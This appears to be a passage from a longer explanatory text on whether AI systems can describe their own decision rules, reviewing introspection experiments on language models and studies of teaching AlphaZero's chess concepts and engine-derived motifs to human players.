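Haiku's account of addition could have come from a textbook. Researchers can exclude this possibility by giving a model a rule that nobody has described, then asking the model to describe it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They also tested whether training could make the models' answers more accurate.

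### Preferences made of random numbers

The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth chooses between apartments, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option has five attributes, and each character has a hidden weight for each attribute, drawn at random from −100 to 100. The character puts the attributes on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight, and chooses the option with the higher total.

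Suppose, with made-up numbers and only three attributes, that Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area, 100 for ceiling height and 30 for natural light. Apartment A scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 on these, and apartment B scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The total for A is −54 + 40 + 15 = 1, and the total for B is −12 + 30 + 15 = 33. Macbeth chooses B, the smaller apartment with the lower ceiling.

The experiment had four steps:

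1. The researchers fine-tuned each model, which means they gave an already trained model further training on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 50 choices by each character. They never included the weights.
2. Each model made 50 new choices for each character. The researchers fitted a regression to these choices to estimate the weights the model was now using.
3. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the model ten more pairs of options per character. It had to state how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without giving its choice.
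4. The researchers averaged the stated weights and compared them with the weights from step 2.

The researchers wrote the models' decision rule themselves, which gave them a firmer standard than studies of human experts have. The surgeons' reference procedures, for example, contained only what surgeons could state. The researchers could also measure how well each model had learned the rule. The weights the models used correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87.

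Random weights also prevent a model from succeeding through common sense, since Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. As a check, the researchers asked the same questions of the original models, which had not learned the preferences. The table gives the correlation between the weights each model reported and the weights inferred from the choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
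| Original model, asked about the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in self-report as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody had trained, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody had trained, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The second row is already surprising. Nobody had trained the models to describe the preferences, yet they could do so moderately well.

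### What training in self-report added

For the third row, the researchers fine-tuned the models again, this time on correct statements of the weights for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results.

These correlations give a rough estimate of how often the reported rules would make the same choice as the model. Two sets of weights with a correlation of *r* differ in direction by an angle of arccos *r*. If the options vary about equally in every direction, the two rules disagree on a share of choices equal to that angle divided by 180 degrees. A correlation of 0.54 gives 57 degrees, so the rules agree on about 68 per cent of choices. A correlation of 0.74 gives 42 degrees and about 77 per cent agreement. Even the better reports would be a mediocre substitute for the model, since tossing a coin would give 50 per cent agreement.

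The last two rows show how far the gain carried over. Plunkett and colleagues had the models choose for 100 new characters, for example picking a cereal for Jean Valjean. The models had not been trained on preferences for these characters. Training in self-report helped slightly more than it had with the trained preferences. But a model that picks Jean Valjean's cereal by common sense can also describe the choice by common sense. The random weights in the trained preferences had guarded against this. The new decisions also had the same form as the old ones, with two options and five attributes.

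According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80. The trained models came close to this, and probably did better than the business students who wrote rules for their own grading of lecturers. The models are therefore about as articulate as people are about choices of this kind, but not necessarily more articulate than an expert describing a skill.

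A model's choices, if enough can be collected, are a better source for its decision weights than its own report. The researchers scored the reports against weights they had estimated by regression on the choices. Self-report would be more useful for behaviour that is too rare or too difficult to sample.

### Training models to describe their internal features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe measurements of a network's interior. The network they described was Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose weights Meta has published. They trained models to answer three kinds of question, each with an answer that the researchers could obtain independently:

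- **What does a feature respond to?** The answers came from an existing catalogue of labels. The researchers also had another model predict from each description where in a text the feature would be active, and compared this with where it was active.
- **What happens if part of the calculation changes?** The researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its internal numbers with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded any change in the output.
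- **What happens if part of the question is missing?** They removed, for example, a hint that the answer was B and recorded whether the model still chose B.

They then compared a trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B with other models trained to explain it. These are the scores out of 100 for the first kind of question. The first column of figures shows a language model's grades for how closely each description matched the catalogue. The other two columns show how well the descriptions predicted activity for patterns unlike those in training.

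| Explainer | New features | Whole internal states | Differences between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the most similar training feature's label | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

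The model explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained it. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for the other two kinds of question, and they call this privileged access. But the predecessor did just as well, and the larger model improved greatly once the researchers had trained a conversion between its internal numbers and the target's. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from sharing a format for these numbers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel likewise attribute it to architecture in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), since a model always works in its own format.

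For the feature descriptions, the researchers took a pattern from the unchanged original model and fed it to the explainer in place of a word, so the explainer did not have to observe itself at work. This makes the method promising for reading networks, whether or not it counts as self-report. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* describes a version that needs less compute, in which adding a few thousand numbers is enough to improve a model's descriptions of its own patterns. Without them, the descriptions were sometimes plausible but made up.

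Later studies disagree about whether models predict their own behaviour better than outsiders do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes two models, each trained on data about its own behaviour and on the same kind of data about the other's. Both improved, but each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

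The difference may arise because the outsider in the first study saw only inputs and outputs, while the outsider in the second had the same training data as the model it was predicting. If so, much of the advantage that models have over outsiders comes from information that an outsider could also learn.

### Accurate reports that bypass the decision

A model could report Macbeth's weights correctly even if its report doesn't depend on the process that makes it choose the smaller apartment. Fine-tuning on his choices might separately produce a tendency to choose apartments with low ceilings and a stored fact that Macbeth likes them. The report would then be true, but it would stay the same if the decision process changed.

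Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, named this problem and acknowledged that it affects their own experiment on preferences. They compared it to a person who correctly says that a mental shortcut influenced a decision, but says so only because they read in a popular book that people generally use it.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions for a report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, depend causally on the internal state it describes, not be inferred from the model's own earlier output, and come from a representation of that state rather than a direct translation of it into words. Plunkett and colleagues measured accuracy and used separate conversations to keep the models from inferring their weights from their choices. They did not test the causal condition, which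 matters most for procedure extraction because a report that relies on a stored fact instead of the state itself may be wrong in situations that the training did not cover. The fourth condition matters less to an engineer.

Morris and Plunkett propose a control in which the experimenter changes the internal state in a way that could affect the report only through that state. They thought an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this. Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal numbers, then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Morris and Plunkett later added a note of doubt, because a reader had pointed out that the injection might simply incline the model to say yes as a way of bringing up the concept.

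Singh and colleagues added trials in which an instruction in the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, but nobody directly changed its internal activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which could often detect real injections, frequently reported these trials as injections too. Even when given a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, the models could not reliably tell the two apart. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

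Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, applied the control more directly by having models report a single internal number, such as how active one unit was at a particular word. After ordinary training, the models' reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the number while the model was running, the reports for units in the later layers were almost unrelated to the new value, except at the end of the text. The models had presumably learned to predict the usual value from other signals.

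When Tang and colleagues included overwritten values in the training, the reports tracked the changes much more closely. They were also more accurate on unfamiliar material, such as Bengali text. The ability extended to new positions in a text but not to units or layers left out of training. A model can therefore learn to base its reports on its own internal state, at least for one number at a time, but an accurate report is poor evidence that it has done so.

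### Where the preferences are stored

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the preference experiment on Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between intended and actual preference weights. Only the largest showed signs of reporting the new preferences accurately. The 4-billion and 8-billion models ended with negative scores, meaning their reports tended to be the opposite of their actual preferences. The researchers could not explain this result.

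After some adjustment of the training settings, the largest model learned to choose long before it could report:

| Training steps | Intended and actual weights | Actual and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A score of 0.83 is impressive for a model that had not been trained on reports, but Atkinson and colleagues had picked the best of 15 combinations of settings, judged by the average score for choosing and reporting. In a similar search with Google's Gemma-4 models, some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model reported accurately, while others that chose equally well scored 0.3 or less on their reports. A model can therefore report its decision rules accurately without being trained to do so, but choosing well does not guarantee accurate reports.

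The difference seems to depend on where in the network the preferences end up. When the researchers removed the newly trained weights layer by layer, they found that the model that reported accurately depended on layers five or six earlier than the model that reported inaccurately. They suspect that the preferences have to be available early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use them. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had reported badly when they trained all 40. Its reports became markedly more accurate, but training only the later layers did not have this effect.

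This is the best evidence so far that how well a network can describe a skill depends on how it learned the skill, as well as on the skill itself. Further practice at choosing made the preferences easier to report, whereas Anderson proposed that practice makes steps harder for people to report.

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for signs that choosing and reporting used the same mechanism. They trained 32 pairs of small additions to the network, each pair on one new character. Both additions in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of an addition contributed to choosing and to reporting, and scored how similar the two patterns were. The similarity score averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36).

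They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other. The models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the behaviour. This is evidence that the choices and the reports share a source, rather than the reports drawing on a separately stored fact. However, the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so the method cannot yet be used to certify an individual model. Some models that reported accurately had low scores and may have reached the right answer in another way.

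### Five numbers and a form to fill in

These rules are very simple. Macbeth's whole procedure is five weights, with no order of steps and no exceptions. By comparison, the cricothyrotomy procedure had 46 steps, and R1 had 6,200 rules by 1987. All 100 characters together have only 500 weights, and a model needs five of them to answer any one question.

The question also removed the main difficulty that experts had, because it named the five attributes. The model only had to give each one a number, and Plunkett and colleagues discarded any reply that left one out or invented another. Surgeons had to think of the steps themselves, and they did not recall them all even when prompted. The preference experiments can therefore show that a model misjudged a weight, but not how much it would have left out if it had to list the attributes itself.

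Researchers could test a harder procedure while still knowing the correct answer. They could fine-tune a model on the outputs of a hidden rule set with a fixed order and some rare exceptions, then have it write out the rules without a form to fill in. A separate program could apply the written rules to new cases, including the exceptions. The researchers could also change part of the model's internal process to see whether its account changed.

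## AlphaZero: teaching a network's chess concepts to grandmasters

The researchers who trained GPT-4o on Macbeth's taste in apartments had written his preferences themselves, so they knew what a correct description would contain. Nobody has a written rule for how AlphaZero plays chess. The Google DeepMind program learned by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and became stronger than any person. It produces no language, so nobody can ask it to explain a move.

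*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes an earlier search for ideas that people already had, in which researchers accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that people did not have in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first released as a preprint in 2023). They tested whether grandmasters who had studied examples of an idea could then find AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

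### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to explore lines of play. Each position produces 16,384 numbers in one of the network layers that Schut and colleagues studied. They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

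The method had six steps:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. A gap of that size means that the stronger version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. Ideas that separate the two probably emerged late in training.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it had rated lower.
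3. They looked for weights that gave the preferred line a higher score than the others at each move. If the plan was to prevent something, the preferred line had to score lower. They chose the weights with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero.
4. They found other positions in which the same weights separated the preferred line from a rejected one. These positions are the concept's *prototypes*.
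5. They checked whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it on some prototypes and tested it on others.
6. They checked whether the concept was new. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main patterns in each set of internal numbers. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced its weights more accurately.

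For step 3, suppose the network had only three internal numbers. After the first move, they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 on the preferred line, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 on the rejected one. Only the second number is higher on the preferred line. If it is also higher there after each later move, a weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others will separate the lines.

With 16,384 numbers, many sets of weights will separate a few lines of play by coincidence, so most candidate concepts will not apply to other positions. Step 5 eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts and step 6 removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original set.

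Surviving step 6 is limited evidence that an idea is new, because grandmasters' games show only part of what they know. An idea they understand but usually reject would be rare in their games and could pass as new.

### The grandmasters' scores

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. Each player first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 prototype positions, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. There are no scores for the middle stage, when the players were shown the answers.

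| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would be correct if the second score were 7 out of 16.

All four players improved, but if each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, that would happen by chance one time in 16. The first player also accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers, and a player who starts with zero can't do worse. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each test, the second test could well have been easier for some players.

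Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But these results can't produce a standard error below about 0.32, even if the gains and losses were as similar in size as the totals allow. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero. That is still some evidence of improvement, but much less than the published figure implies. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

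### What a control group would have shown

The study had no control group, unlike the trials of surgical courses based on cognitive task analysis. Solving a dozen difficult puzzles and studying the answers is useful practice in itself. It would also show players that the right move in these puzzles is often quiet and looks unnatural, and they could then look for such moves without having learned any particular concept.

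Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They argue that such a hint would influence top players less because they routinely look for unobvious ideas. But these players had missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the first test, so a general hint could still have helped them considerably.

As a control for the student network, the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved less than it did with prototypes. They could have run a similar control with the grandmasters by showing some of them AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the researchers could also have tested each player on concepts that only another player had studied. If scores had risen just as much on those concepts, that would have meant the players had learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

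### Missing concept or missed calculation

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The only difference from playing it there directly is that Black's pawn is now on h6, which weakens the position of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be losing.

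Schut and colleagues say that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea. The Lichess post therefore suggests that grandmasters may know the concepts but miss a critical move in the variations. If so, AlphaZero found the bishop move because it calculates better, and there was no new concept to teach. The example fits this explanation well, since the case for the bishop move depends on seeing a queen sacrifice several moves ahead. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans (2025)* similarly notes that chess engines' evaluations often depend on a precise sequence of moves that most players could not carry out.

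A different test could help separate the two explanations. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability (2025)* proposes showing people new positions and asking them to predict whether a given machine concept is present. A player who had learned the concept could do this without calculating the best move.

### What the players said

The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". One said that a quiet queen move in another puzzle for the same concept stopped a knight from reaching e4, protected a pawn, and placed the queen better for a later pawn advance. That advance would normally look too risky because White's king stood behind the advancing pawn.

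These explain individual moves well, but none states a concept as a rule. The players had little chance to find one, because Schut and colleagues never told them which puzzles belonged together. The researchers could not supply a rule either. They described one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warned that any label would oversimplify. For the concept behind the bishop and queen moves, they wrote that it was not immediately clear what the positions had in common, though they found that the concept was related to two known ideas, gaining space and recapturing pieces.

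The study therefore did not extract a procedure. The weights are explicit, but using them requires AlphaZero's network and search, which a player at the board doesn't have. If the grandmasters learned the concepts, they learned them from examples, as apprentices learn from a master in Michie's account. An engineer who wanted a written rule would still have to interview the grandmasters. Shapiro's chess experts had at least named the intermediate concepts that made his rules readable.

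It may still be possible to put these concepts into words. Schut and colleagues taught with examples partly because generated explanations can go wrong. They suggest that players could learn more by trying their own moves against AlphaZero and seeing how it replies. A player who saw exactly how the natural bishop move fails might be able to say when the detour through g5 is worth making.

### Whether explanations teach more than examples

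Michie proposed a demanding standard for this kind of teaching, which he called ultra-strong machine learning. A program meets it if its explanations make people better at new cases than they would become by studying examples alone. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express the benefit as

benefit = average score with the explanation − average score after studying only the examples,

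measured on two randomly chosen groups. The grandmaster study has no second group from which to calculate this.

An explicit rule can pass the test. King cites a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably work out a relation from examples, but could apply it to new cases when given a definition that a program had learned. King proposes a similar test for AI in science, in which scientists taught by a program would have to solve problems or design experiments they could not manage before.

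Ai and colleagues tried to replace hand-written explanations with ones from language models. A program first learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to halving the possible locations. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while a one-and-seven split provides only 0.54. Language models then turned the learned program into plain English.

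One group of participants studied without explanations, another received the language models' explanations, and a third received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose the first test to run in each of 15 new problems, which involved circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The language models' explanations gave no advantage over studying without any. The experts' explanations helped participants who had started with higher scores.

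Three language models had rated the generated explanations higher than the kind of hand-written template that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. Two of the three had also written some of the generated explanations. Their ratings did not predict what people would learn. This is a reason to put less trust in the scores from the tutoring study that compared GPT-4o's advice with an expert framework, because a language model assigned those too. Ai and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory, and suspect that explanations stop helping when they are harder to follow than the problem is to solve.

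### Putting an engine's preferences into words

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses language models to write chess ideas as short programs. Each program checks whether a feature, or *motif*, is present in a position. The paper's method, BinProp, keeps a motif if it occurs more often in winning positions than in losing ones and does not largely duplicate a better motif. A material advantage, for example, was present in 61.5 per cent of winning positions and 5.5 per cent of losing ones.

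To explain why the engine Stockfish prefers one move to another, BinProp selects motifs that tend to appear after the better move and not after the worse one. Press and Golubev then test each motif on three kinds of new position: those that follow the better move and keep the advantage, those that follow the worse move, and those that follow the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. A motif should be present only in the first kind, and its score is its lowest accuracy across the three.

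This test is hard to pass by accident. "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the first two kinds of position perfectly, but it would fail if the pawn were still there after the later mistake. Motifs that the language model Fable 5 proposed directly averaged 3.1 per cent, while its motifs with BinProp averaged 29.6 per cent, the best result among eight models.

So readable ideas capture part of what makes the engine's move better, though a score of 29.6 per cent leaves most of it unexplained. Players have long known many of the motifs, such as having two bishops against one. A few are unusual, including one from the model Opus 5 that compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves.

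Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with ones that the same models had written directly. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, which includes an even split. The players did not take a test afterwards. Press and Golubev do not claim that the motifs match Stockfish's internal reasoning, and their explanations come from outside the engine. The AlphaZero concepts came from inside the network but, unlike these explanations, have no explicit form.

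### Learning from engines in Go

Go players have had years to learn from programs stronger than themselves. *AI Finds A Way (2026)* cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human play had improved since such programs appeared. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go (2026)*, researchers used the engine KataGo to measure how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depended on each other. This dependence had become stronger in professional games since AI arrived, and closer to that in the engines' own games.

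This evidence covers far more players than the grandmaster study, but it has no control group either, and professionals' training may have changed in other ways over the same years. It also concerns what players learned from engines in general, so it can't show whether they would learn more from concepts taken from inside a network.

Some newer Go programs explain their moves in English, including LoGos, a language model that recommends moves and analyses positions. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente (2026)* cites earlier work in which Go language models chose appropriate moves but gave inaccurate explanations and misused the game's terms. A student might therefore do better to copy such a program's moves and ignore its explanations.
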